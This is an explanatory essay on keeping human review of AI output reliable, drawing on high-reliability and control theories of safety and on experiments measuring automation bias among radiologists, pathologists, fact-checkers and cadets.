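**Preoccupation with failure** means treating a small error as a sign that something larger may be wrong. In the two weeks before the New Mexico fire, four planned burns nearby escaped. A review team with this habit would record every error it caught, however trivial, and look for more of the same kind. For example, if a brief contained an altered quotation, the team would recheck other briefs from the same tool. Anthropic did something similar in July 2026, when it searched its own test logs in response to another company's incident. The team would worry if it went a month without finding errors, and might plant a few to test whether reviewers were still checking carefully.

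People also have to be willing to report their own mistakes. Weick and colleagues describe a sailor who was commended for reporting a lost tool on a carrier, even though the report grounded every aircraft. They also cite team researcher Amy Edmondson's finding that better-led nursing units reported more errors because their staff were more open. A manager who ranks reviewers by how few errors they report would therefore reward the wrong people. The Navy did not follow this principle perfectly, since crews corrected the wrong engine settings in time and it might have learned from those near misses.

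The New Mexico fire also had a subtle error behind it. Mike Powell, who was in charge of the burn, rated its difficulty using a scale of 1, 2 and 3 that he found on the internet. The National Park Service's scale was 1, 3 and 5, and nobody at five federal agencies had noticed that the online version was wrong. Powell used it correctly and got a rating of low to moderate difficulty. The right scale would have given moderate to high, and Powell was not qualified to lead a high-complexity burn. **Reluctance to simplify** is the habit of asking what a rating like that is based on.

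For a legal team, the equivalent might be a green tick from citation-checking software. The tick may mean only that the case exists, so someone has to ask what the software checked. The team would also want reviewers with different backgrounds, because a subject specialist may notice a missing argument that a careful proofreader would not. According to Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work*, staff at Diablo Canyon remind themselves that they have neither experienced nor worked out every way the plant could fail. A checklist of known AI errors is incomplete for the same reason.

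**Sensitivity to operations** means knowing what is happening where people do the work. On the morning after the burn began, the exhausted crew asked for help to stop the fire from escaping. The dispatcher replied that fresh firefighters were available only for a fire that had already escaped. In an office, managers would need to know how many drafts each reviewer gets, how long the reviewer spends on them, and whether the vendor has changed the model. Managers who know only the policy that "a lawyer reviews every document" won't know that the lawyer now has four minutes for each.

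Some errors will still get through, so the organisation must be able to contain them. Weick and Sutcliffe call this **commitment to resilience**. A hospital that finds a fault in its AI scribe should be able to identify every note the tool wrote that month, correct the notes and warn the doctors who relied on them. Staff would do this better if they had practised. Resilience also requires spare capacity. Carriers normally run some units below their limits so that they can take over from one that fails, whereas the crew in New Mexico had been working for close to thirty hours when relief arrived. In an article about another fire, Weick gave the credo of people who avoid accidents on carriers: don't get into anything unless you have a way out. For a firm that depends on an AI tool, the way out is to keep enough people who can do the work without it.

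The last habit, **deference to expertise**, lets whoever knows most about a problem make the decision. A trainee who has read the cited case could stop a partner from filing the brief. Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld originally called this "underspecification of structures". Roberts describes decisions as still following the hierarchy in routine operations, but moving to the experts in emergencies or when the pace is high. This is a problem for review teams because a subtle error does not look like an emergency. The trainee would need the right to stop a filing during routine work, as the sailor on deck can stop a landing.

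Deference to experts can go too far. Paul Gleason, a famous firefighter, took over the New Mexico burn when it was already in trouble. Weick and Sutcliffe raise what they call the remote possibility that others relaxed because they assumed Gleason would notice anything important. A team could make the same mistake with a respected senior reviewer, or could come to treat the AI as the expert, which would be automation bias.

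### Applying the idea to AI

In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argued that a dangerous AI application is only as safe as the organisation that uses it. He proposed designing AI systems and their human teams so that together they have the five habits. The AI would watch for anomalies and near misses in its own behaviour and in the team's. It would combine several different models, so that an error in one would do less harm, and it would pass each problem to the person best able to handle it. Dietterich presented this as a research programme and did not test any of it in the paper.

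Dietterich's most practical suggestion is not to use AI where the people around it cannot achieve high reliability. The police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events. They caught 234 people with outstanding warrants, but the system also raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of its alarms were wrong. Dietterich thought the police could still use it safely at such events if people checked every alarm and looked for patterns in the mistakes. An officer with a body camera, facing someone who might be armed, has no time to do that, so the same software could be dangerous there. By this standard, before buying an AI tool, an organisation should decide whether it will have time to check the output.

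Dietterich also wanted AI to monitor the people, detect complacency or overconfidence, and have the power to halt operations. Software can already record whether reviewers open the cases cited, and it would be a useful warning if they usually didn't. But it cannot easily measure whether a reviewer understood a case, and a lawyer who knows that clicks are counted may open cases without reading them.

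The US Navy has tried to spread these practices beyond its carriers. In 1988 the *Vincennes*, a cruiser with an automated defence system called Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), which Dietterich cites, the Navy then adopted high-reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers. So skilled crews elsewhere in the Navy had not picked up the carriers' habits on their own, although the Navy apparently thought it could teach them.

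An organisation may not keep such habits. Williams and Yampolskiy, who apply accident theories to AI, draw on work by Shrivastava and colleagues that treats the two schools as describing different periods in an organisation's life. In their account, an organisation starts out reliable, then drifts in much the way Vaughan described, until an unusual situation demands close coordination that its people are no longer prepared for. High-reliability theory describes how organisations resist this drift, and normal accident theory describes what can happen when they do not. For example, a law firm might begin by having someone read every cited case, switch to spot checks after a good year, and still be doing spot checks when a new model starts making a different kind of error.

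### The conditions behind the record

Aircraft carriers replaced their people constantly but were cautious about replacing equipment. In 1987 the operators of sophisticated radars still logged data with grease pencils, and crews generally changed a method only after some unit had shown in the field that the new one was better. AI review often reverses this, since reviewers may stay for years while the vendor changes the model every few months. A reviewer who has learned that the old model gets page numbers wrong may not know where to look for the new one's mistakes. A team could practise with each new model before relying on it, using documents whose errors the team already knows, but only if it controls when the model changes.

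Feedback on a carrier is fast, and nobody can overlook a lost aircraft. Under the audit formula Lijo uses, after 250,000 landings without a loss from a wrong setting, we can be 95% sure that such losses happen less than once in about 80,000 landings. A hospital that had processed 250,000 AI-written notes without a complaint could not draw a similar conclusion. If a note wrongly records that a doctor found no masses, the error may not come to light for years, if ever. The hospital would have to check a sample of notes against recordings of the consultations.

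Constant practice is easier to reproduce. On a busy day a carrier's crew makes between 600 and 1,000 engine settings, and it trains for months beforehand. Reviewers of AI output also check many drafts, but most of those drafts are correct, so the reviewers may get little practice at finding errors. Planting errors in the drafts would give them that practice, with feedback soon enough to learn from.

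Funding may be the hardest condition to meet. Roberts lists Rochlin's criteria for these organisations, including that they must be reliable to be allowed to operate and cannot easily trade safety for output. Bourrier also stresses that society has to demand operation without failures. That demand helps justify having a dozen people listen to an engine setting, although even the Navy cut a workup short to save money. Most firms buy AI tools to save working hours, and a dozen readers for every brief would cost more than the tool saves. A fine like the one in *Mata* is far less serious than losing an aircraft. A hospital has a much better reason to pay for several independent checks on a drug dose than a law firm has for a routine contract.

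## The case for changing the task instead of relying on vigilance

Having a dozen people listen to every engine setting can catch a wrong one, but it takes a lot of labor. Engineers can sometimes change the equipment instead. For example, if opening the door of a high-voltage cabinet cuts the power, an electrician who forgets to switch it off is safe, whether they are new or have twenty years of experience. For AI errors, this means spending less effort on keeping reviewers alert and more on arranging the work so that a lapse does little harm.

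Leveson and colleagues set out the general argument in 2009. They criticised both Perrow and the high-reliability researchers, mainly for assuming that accidents happen because parts fail.

### What the older theories leave out

Accident records do not fit Perrow's grid very well. He placed nuclear weapons and aircraft in the dangerous corner, but no nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident and airliners rarely crash. Mining has always been dangerous even though he thought it much less complex, but this is weak evidence against the grid because he expected ordinary accidents in simple systems. Leveson and colleagues object more convincingly that he gave each industry a single position, although engineers can build a simple reactor or a complicated one. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have judged some systems partly by how often they had accidents, which would make his argument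 circular.

He was also pessimistic because he thought every safety measure adds parts and so makes a system more complex. Backups do this, and they can also make people overconfident. The backup O-rings in *Challenger*'s booster joints helped persuade managers that a launch in the cold would be safe, but the failure of the first ring led to the failure of the second. Leveson and colleagues rank backups among the least effective and most costly ways to make a system safe. Engineers can also replace a toxic material with a harmless one, separate parts that should not affect each other, or shape plugs to fit only the right sockets, and many of these changes make a system simpler.

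They object that the high-reliability school draws its lessons from unusual places. Carrier crews knew almost everything technical about their work, their methods changed slowly, and in peacetime their whole purpose was to launch and land aircraft safely. Even the sailor's right to stop a landing is a special case, because stopping is almost always safe on a carrier. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing can come too close to an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. In AI review, too, stopping is safer in some settings than in others. A trainee can hold back a brief due next week without harming anyone, but a nurse who holds back a drug because the AI-written note looks odd may hurt the patient. The nurse therefore needs a quick way to reach the doctor as well as the right to refuse.

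### Reliable parts in unsafe systems

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a part does what its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. Leveson's *Safety-III*, a paper on healthcare, illustrates the difference with a gun. The gun is equally reliable in an empty desert and in a crowded mall, but firing it is safe only in the desert.

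The Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 although all its parts probably worked. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a false signal, as engineers knew they would. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. Nobody had considered how the legs and the software would affect each other.

A law office can fail in the same way. Suppose its AI tool must cite real cases on the right topic, its checking software must confirm that each case exists, and its lawyer must fix whatever the software flags. Even if all three do this perfectly, the office can still file a brief that describes a decision as the opposite of what it was, as happened in *Farris*. Making each part more reliable would not help, because nobody is assigned to read the cases.

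A safe system can also contain unreliable parts. A tool may invent one citation in ten, but the invented cases will not reach the judge if the office's software rejects every citation it can't find in a court database. A reviewer's detection rate therefore does not settle whether an organisation is safe. A low rate may be tolerable if something else stops the dangerous errors, while reviewers who look for the wrong thing may leave the organisation unsafe despite a high rate.

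### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's alternative treats an accident as a failure of control. It starts with constraints, which are conditions that must always hold, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. A controller, which may be a person, a program or a department, enforces each constraint. The controller acts, gets feedback on the result, and uses it to update its picture of what is going on, which Leveson calls a process model.

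Many accidents happen because this picture is wrong. The operators at Three Mile Island, for example, believed a valve was closed when it was open. Leveson and colleagues also give the example of a health minister who has received no reports of problems with a town's water and so believes it is fine.

Most of the AI scribes tested in Ontario recorded a wrong drug. A hospital could, for example, require the drug and dose in a patient's note to match the doctor's order, and enforce this constraint at three levels.

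| Controller | Picture it relies on | Action | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record software | The doctor's electronic order | Blocks a note that names a different drug or dose | A log of mismatches and how doctors resolved them |
| Doctor | Memory of the visit | Corrects the draft and signs it | The part of the recording behind each sentence |
| Hospital safety team | An estimate of how often signed notes are wrong | Changes the settings, retrains staff or withdraws the tool | Checks of randomly chosen notes against recordings |

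The software can check drug names against a separate source, the order. It has no such source for the phrase "no masses found", so the doctor has to catch any error there. If clicking on a sentence played the matching part of the recording, a sentence with no match would be easy to spot. The safety team's random checks show whether the other two levels still work. Without them, the hospital, like the minister, may hear no complaints only because nobody has noticed the errors.

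The logic of this approach is stronger than the evidence for it. Leveson and colleagues had applied it to the space shuttle programme, missile defence, outpatient surgery and other areas, but they mostly analysed risks rather than comparing accident rates with and without the method. Their most impressive example is SUBSAFE, a US Navy programme that covers only the integrity of submarine hulls and recovery from flooding. In the programme's first 45 years, the Navy did not lose a submarine because of a failure of hull integrity. Researchers chose SUBSAFE, like the aircraft carriers, after it had succeeded, and they warn against copying it without changes. But it is an example of people enforcing a narrow constraint for decades, which is much easier than being careful about everything.

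### Building the check into the work

The simplest redesign for legal work is to look up every citation automatically. Software can confirm that each case exists and compare each quotation with the original, word by word, before anyone can file the brief. This would have stopped the invented cases in *Mata* and the false quotations in *Farris*. Software is less reliable at judging whether a case supports a claim. Even the best system that Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested missed some misrepresented cases. A lawyer would still have to read the cases that matter, but could use the time saved by the automatic checks to do so.

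Many programming teams already do something similar by blocking any change that fails the tests. But the block catches only errors that the tests cover, and the faulty patch that Bai and colleagues describe passed because nobody had tested it with hostile inputs. A team could add such tests, or go further and forbid programs to build commands from outside text. If a program may run only a fixed list of commands, and passes outside text to them purely as data, an attacker cannot insert a new command. A tool can search the code for violations of that rule, so the reviewer no longer has to notice each one.

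Designers can make checking faster where a person still has to judge. For example, clicking on a citation might open the decision at the right passage, with the quoted words highlighted. In Lijo's model, faster checking helps more than a better AI tool. When his reviewers stop checking depends on how long it takes to find an error. In the earlier example, that took 5 minutes, and they stopped when the chance of a remaining error was about 0.85%. If the interface cuts that time to 1 minute, they continue until that chance is about 0.17%, and residual errors fall by four-fifths.

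### Dividing the work between people and AI

AI can do part of the checking too. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested two ways of combining AI checks with human judgement. The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini was accurate. An AI checker searched the web, picked out evidence and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, used the most common verdict, and treated the level of agreement as the checker's confidence. They also had 475 people from Prolific, an online recruitment platform, check the sentences without help.

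The AI was more accurate than people overall, but people did better on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less. The figures for the other 1,638 sentences can be calculated from those the study reports.

| Sentences | AI correct | People correct (majority vote) |
|---|---|---|
| 280 with low AI confidence | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| 1,638 others | about 92% | about 82% |
| All 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

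Using the human verdict for the 280 difficult sentences and the AI's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers then tried nine ways of helping people with the difficult ones. Only showing them the search results and quoted evidence, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, significantly improved their average accuracy. People who saw the reasoning and verdict did better when the AI was right but worse when it was wrong, which is automation bias again. With evidence alone, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on the sentences the AI had judged correctly and did not fall on the others. With this help and a majority vote, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

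At that level about 167 sentences were still wrong, and roughly 125 of them, or three-quarters, were among the 1,638 accepted on the AI's verdict alone, with no human review. Replacing the AI's verdicts on those 1,638 with human ones would have added errors, so full automation was more accurate. A company checking marketing copy could accept these unreviewed errors, but a hospital would also want to consider how much harm each error could do, and might have a doctor check every drug dose, however confident the AI was.

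The advantage did not last in its original form. When the researchers tested people from the same pool again, unaided individuals judged 82.7% of the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. Showing people evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than having no help. An organisation would therefore have to keep testing whether its tools still help its reviewers.

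Two follow-up studies, which share a lead researcher with the first, had less success. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that choosing between human and AI answers by confidence gained only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including conversations in which an AI might be lying and plans that might be unsafe. People were right and the AI wrong on 12.7% of the items, so always picking the right answer when either had it would have raised accuracy from the AI's 65.3% to 78.0%, but nobody knew in advance which answer to trust. Across 260 set-ups, choosing by confidence did slightly worse on average than relying on either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

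People also caught fewer of the AI's mistakes when they had its help. When Shi and colleagues showed people three candidate answers from the AI, the share of tasks they got right among those the AI got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, while their overall accuracy barely changed. The researchers did not establish that the help caused the drop, and they had deliberately chosen tasks that were hard for AI.

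All three studies used online workers with little at stake, so they do not show how lawyers or doctors would respond. They do suggest that review software should show evidence before a verdict, and that an organisation should check confident answers until it has measured how often they are wrong on its own work.

### Proofs that a program can check

Redesign has gone furthest in mathematics. In a machine-checked proof, every step is written in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check works the same way no matter who wrote the proof or how careful they were. If an AI model produces a thousand bad proofs and one good one, the program will reject the thousand, so the system is safe in Leveson's sense even though one part is unreliable.

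On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers because a sign error had broken an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. These changes included repairs to proofs, corrected statements and clearer assumptions, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

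Many of the manuscripts had no machine-checked proof. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%. In its own notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." It is unclear who found the sign error. The broken argument almost certainly had no complete machine-checked proof, because Lean would have rejected an argument that depended on a wrong sign.

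Machine checking can also help with proofs written by people. In 2012 a team led by the computer scientist Georges Gonthier finished a machine-checked proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, an important step towards classifying the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. The original proof, published in 1963, is about 250 pages long. Mathematicians who write and review proofs of that length are experts with reputations to protect, but they can still miss a mistake, whereas the program checks every step.

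However, the program checks only the formal statement, so a person has to judge whether that statement matches the intended problem. Four days after the release, when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. A mismatch can be very small. In Lean, subtracting 1 from 0 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because that number system has no negatives. Someone who forgets this may state a slightly different theorem than they intended, and its proof will still pass.

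A machine-checked proof can reduce what people must read from thousands of pages to a statement and its definitions, but an error in the definitions can be as subtle as any in the proof. Engineers have the same problem with other software. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) traces most software-related accidents to mistakes about what the program was supposed to do, as with the Mars lander.

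Most professional work has no formal statement that a program can check. A program can verify the dates in a contract, the arithmetic in a set of accounts or the match between a drug order and a note, but it has no comparable way to verify that a contract protects the client or that a diagnosis fits the patient. Organisations still depend on people to notice when those judgements are wrong.

### Where the three views disagree

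People in the high-reliability tradition expect expertise to protect an organisation, because experienced sailors can hear that something is wrong with a landing before they can say what. Perrow would answer that the operators at Three Mile Island were also trained, and that they had been taught to cut back the water. Leveson and colleagues accept that front-line workers sometimes prevent accidents by ignoring procedures, but point out that others have caused accidents by doing the same. On their account, an expert needs the right information as well as good judgement. By the same reasoning, a senior lawyer who never sees the cited case has little advantage over a trainee who does.

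The sources also disagree about whether incentives make people more vigilant. Carrier crews have a very strong reason to be careful, but the Navy still found it worthwhile to reward people for speaking up. The near misses Sagan studied suggest that people with careers to protect may hide errors, and that pressure to produce can outweigh the fear of an accident. Leveson thinks hospitals have put too much effort into changing doctors and nurses, who have little control over how a hospital runs. If that is right, a faster way to open cited cases would help a law firm catch errors more than a larger fine would.

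How much extra reviewers help depends on whether they are independent. On an aircraft carrier, having many people listen makes it more likely that somebody notices a wrong setting. Sagan worried about social shirking, in which each person makes less effort because others share the responsibility. Even diligent people can make the same mistake. Dulac and colleagues describe an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the seals off the new oil plugs in every one, so the two spare engines were no protection. Two lawyers who rely on the same AI summary of a case could likewise miss the same error.

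The last disagreement is about whether **routine checks** keep working. High-reliability researchers think that practice, turnover and open argument can keep a routine effective, whereas Vaughan found that competent people gradually accepted warning signs as normal. Leveson and colleagues also expect controls to weaken over time and want organisations to measure whether they still work. Automating a check removes the problem of boredom, but the check can still become ineffective. For example, a citation checker built to find invented cases will keep running but miss the new errors if the AI tool stops inventing cases and starts misdescribing real ones.

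## Does expertise help people notice AI errors?

The students in Skitka's flight simulation followed most of the aid's wrong instructions, but they were not pilots. Experienced professionals should find it easier to tell when advice about their own work is wrong. Several groups of researchers have tested this by giving professionals, mostly doctors, wrong AI advice on tasks from their field. Experience helped, but in one experiment even the most experienced participants gave the wrong answer more than half the time when the advice was wrong.

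### Radiologists reading scans

In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated only about one mammogram in five correctly. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls the study the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias.

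A newer experiment found a much smaller effect among specialists. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are artery bulges that can burst, in 20 brain scans. They read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI product that marks suspicious places and once without. The AI had mistakenly marked a harmless vessel in ten of the scans.

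The table compares the two experiments. For the brain scans, it gives the share of these harmless vessels that the radiologists rated as certainly not an aneurysm.

| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | Harmless vessels cleared, no AI | Harmless vessels cleared, false AI mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
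| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The least experienced group in the brain-scan study were residents with a year or less of neuroradiology. The false marks led them to recommend a follow-up MRI in 21 of 30 cases, compared with 9 of 30 when they saw the same vessels without AI. But the AI also helped them find every aneurysm, compared with 69% without it.

The unchanged 63.3% comes from only 30 ratings by three very experienced radiologists, so it doesn't rule out a modest effect. The task probably matters too. The AI's false marks were on loops and small branches that can look like aneurysms. Neuroradiologists are trained to tell these apart, and the radiologists could look straight at the marked spot. A suggested BI-RADS rating, by contrast, doesn't point to a particular spot, so the reader can only test it by rating the mammogram again.

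*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) reports an experiment on reading X-rays. Wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points across all participants and by 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised it by about 13 points in both cases. The loss from wrong feedback was far smaller than among the mammogram readers, though students were again more vulnerable.

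Kim and colleagues measured only how radiologists responded to false marks, which can lead to commission errors. Many of their radiologists assumed the makers had designed the AI to catch nearly everything, and they worried little about what it might miss. Experience may protect people less against omission errors. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones.

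### Pathologists counting tumour cells

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 pathology professionals, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a working AI system that gave its own estimate. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

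These estimates affect treatment. One common genetic test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. If a sample has fewer and a pathologist overestimates the percentage, the test may miss a mutation. Rosbach and colleagues therefore counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%.

In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (about 7%), the participant was right without the AI but switched to a wrong answer that matched the AI's. In 29 others, the AI corrected a wrong first judgement. By this measure, the advice did slightly more harm than good. But the AI also brought the average estimate closer to the true percentage, from about 14 points away to about 12. A hospital could therefore judge the same tool harmful or helpful depending on which figure it tracked.

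The 7% is a share of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right and those where the participant was wrong from the start. The chance that wrong advice overturned a correct judgement must therefore have been higher. But nobody made a second set of estimates without AI. Pathologists disagree widely on this task, and some of the 38 might have changed their answers after two weeks anyway.

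Participants had only ten seconds for half the images. The AI led them to abandon correct judgements equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 estimates each. These wrong answers were further off with the countdown, by an average of 28 percentage points instead of 19, but that comparison involves few cases. The full set of estimates provides firmer evidence. Participants moved about 54% of the way from their own first figure towards the AI's when they were hurried, and 48% when they were not.

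More experienced participants shifted their estimates less in response to the AI, as did those who had felt confident in their unaided estimates, but those who felt confident while using the AI shifted more. A manager who asks reviewers how confident they are in a document they checked with AI could easily take high confidence as a sign of careful checking when it reflects the AI's influence.

### Evidence that professionals resist bad advice

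Some researchers think experiments exaggerate automation bias because the participants don't care about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared studies of people who used AI to analyse data and make decisions. Nine found automation bias and four did not. Most of those that found it used paid online workers, or gave experts a task unrelated to their jobs. Three tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of it. The four that found no automation bias also tested experts on realistic tasks.

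Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to review the AI's advice properly, so a hospital doctor may not behave like an online worker paid to finish quickly. But the pattern comes from only seven studies of experts doing realistic work, and the tasks differed as well as the people. Most of the studies that found automation bias asked for predictions, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, which are harder to check than a diagnosis. Wrong suggestions also strongly affected the radiologists in the 2023 mammography experiment, even though they were doing a familiar task.

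A comparison of soldiers in training with civilians also suggests that preparation helps. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Everyone in the public sample was 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

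In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. Among trials with wrong advice, the rates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had gone through extensive testing as when they read that testing was still under way. This information made hardly any difference to the public.

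Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' military and AI training may explain the difference, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets were students with no particular expertise in identifying aircraft, but they got 77% correct in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public, about what guessing would produce. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The adjusted rates allow for practice scores, but five practice trials are a rough measure of skill. The public also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, when fewer people had experience with AI.

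Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. The number of trials suggests that this figure includes trials where people already had the right answer and had nothing to change, so it is a poor measure of distrust. If cadets were just more stubborn, they would follow less bad advice without being better at recognising it. Their response to the adviser's testing record is some evidence against this explanation, but a clearer test would count only trials where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right.

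### Errors outside the reviewer's knowledge

Expertise is usually narrow, while an AI tool will write about almost anything. An employment lawyer reviewing a contract may spot a bad dismissal clause at once but miss a mistake about tax. The lawyer's experience could make this worse if colleagues assume that a senior person has checked the whole document.

Sometimes noticing an error requires knowing what happened in a particular case, which professional training doesn't provide. If an AI scribe writes "no masses found" without basis, a specialist who was not at the consultation is no better placed to spot the error than a first-year resident. In other cases expertise can help, as with the brain scans, where the AI made the kind of mistakes that neuroradiologists learn to recognise. A firm that wants to know whether its experts can catch a tool's errors should therefore find out what errors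 the tool makes and who in the firm would recognise them.

### When checking takes as long as doing the work

A pathologist can estimate the share of tumour cells by eye within seconds. Counting the cells is more accurate but takes too long for routine work. If the AI estimates 30% and the pathologist estimates 20%, counting may be the only way to find out which is right. Experience improves the pathologist's first estimate but doesn't make counting faster. In practice, people compromise between the two estimates. Participants in the pathology experiment gave the AI's figure almost as much weight as their own, which is sensible if both are about equally accurate, but not when the AI is badly wrong.

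Checking takes much less effort when the AI points to something specific. A radiologist can look at a marked vessel and decide whether it is an aneurysm, but has to search the whole scan to confirm that the AI has missed nothing. The most experienced readers in Kim and colleagues' experiment took about 154 seconds per scan without AI and 118 with it. Some of the 36 seconds they saved may have come from finding real aneurysms faster. But a reader who searched as thoroughly as before and also considered the AI's marks would probably have saved very little time.

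Similarly, a lawyer checking an AI-written brief can quickly look up the six cases it cites, but has to redo the research to find out whether it left out a seventh that decides the matter. Nobody will pay for that research if the firm has already promised the client a lower bill because of the AI.

Making checks easier will not help everyone, because people follow bad advice in two ways. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish people who never look at the contrary evidence from those who look at it and still defer to the machine. A quicker way to open the cited case helps the first group but may not help the second, who need a reason to trust their own reading. Both patterns probably occur among doctors. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents explained why they had changed their ratings after seeing an AI's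 output. Sometimes it had drawn attention to something they had overlooked, and about as often they trusted it more than their own first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason.

### Whether skill fades

Expertise may also fade when people rely on AI. People become good at drafting contracts or reading scans by doing it, and they get less practice if an AI does most of the work. World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), an opinion article, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and at some point loses the ability to sense what a contract has left out. On this view, a better tool makes its reviewers worse because they hand over more of the work. The article offers no measurements of this effect, but some exist for doctors who perform colonoscopies.

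In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark possible growths on the video. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland did without such software, before and after their clinics introduced it. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%.

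This is the best direct evidence of fading skill among professionals who use AI, but it has an important weakness. Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a summary for gastroenterologists, that the study was observational. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to colonoscopy without AI, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have been busier. The doctors might also have been less attentive without the software rather than less skilled, in which case they could probably recover quickly.

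The result still matters for review, even though the doctors were working without AI. When the software misses an adenoma, the doctor has to notice it without help, and these doctors had apparently become worse at that. A hospital that measured only AI-assisted colonoscopies might see no decline, because the software would make up for it on the growths it recognises.

Learning with AI may have a different effect. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) retrospectively compared the independent colonoscopies of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later performed better than those who had trained without it. Six doctors are too few to settle the question, since one talented trainee could change the result. But the two findings are compatible, because a beginner may learn what adenomas look like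 from software that points them out, while a doctor who already knows may stop searching as hard.

*The oversight paradox* recommends that professionals regularly work without AI, as pilots fly without the autopilot. A law firm could have each lawyer draft one contract in ten from scratch. Nobody knows whether one in ten would be enough, but the unaided work would at least let the firm notice a decline in its lawyers' skills.

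### How far experts agree on what an error is

Researchers can measure how many errors experts catch only if somebody knows the right answers. This was fairly easy for the brain scans. Two senior neuroradiologists independently reviewed all 20 and agreed on every one, although a colleague had selected the cases beforehand. On open-ended work, experts may hardly agree at all.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured this using AI safety research proposals. An AI model wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers in the field, with between six months and four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal. The researchers agreed on which of two proposals they preferred only 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

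The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Discussion alone did not help, since overall agreement afterwards was 49%. But when a researcher felt very confident after the discussion, researchers from the other pair shared that researcher's preference 68% of the time.

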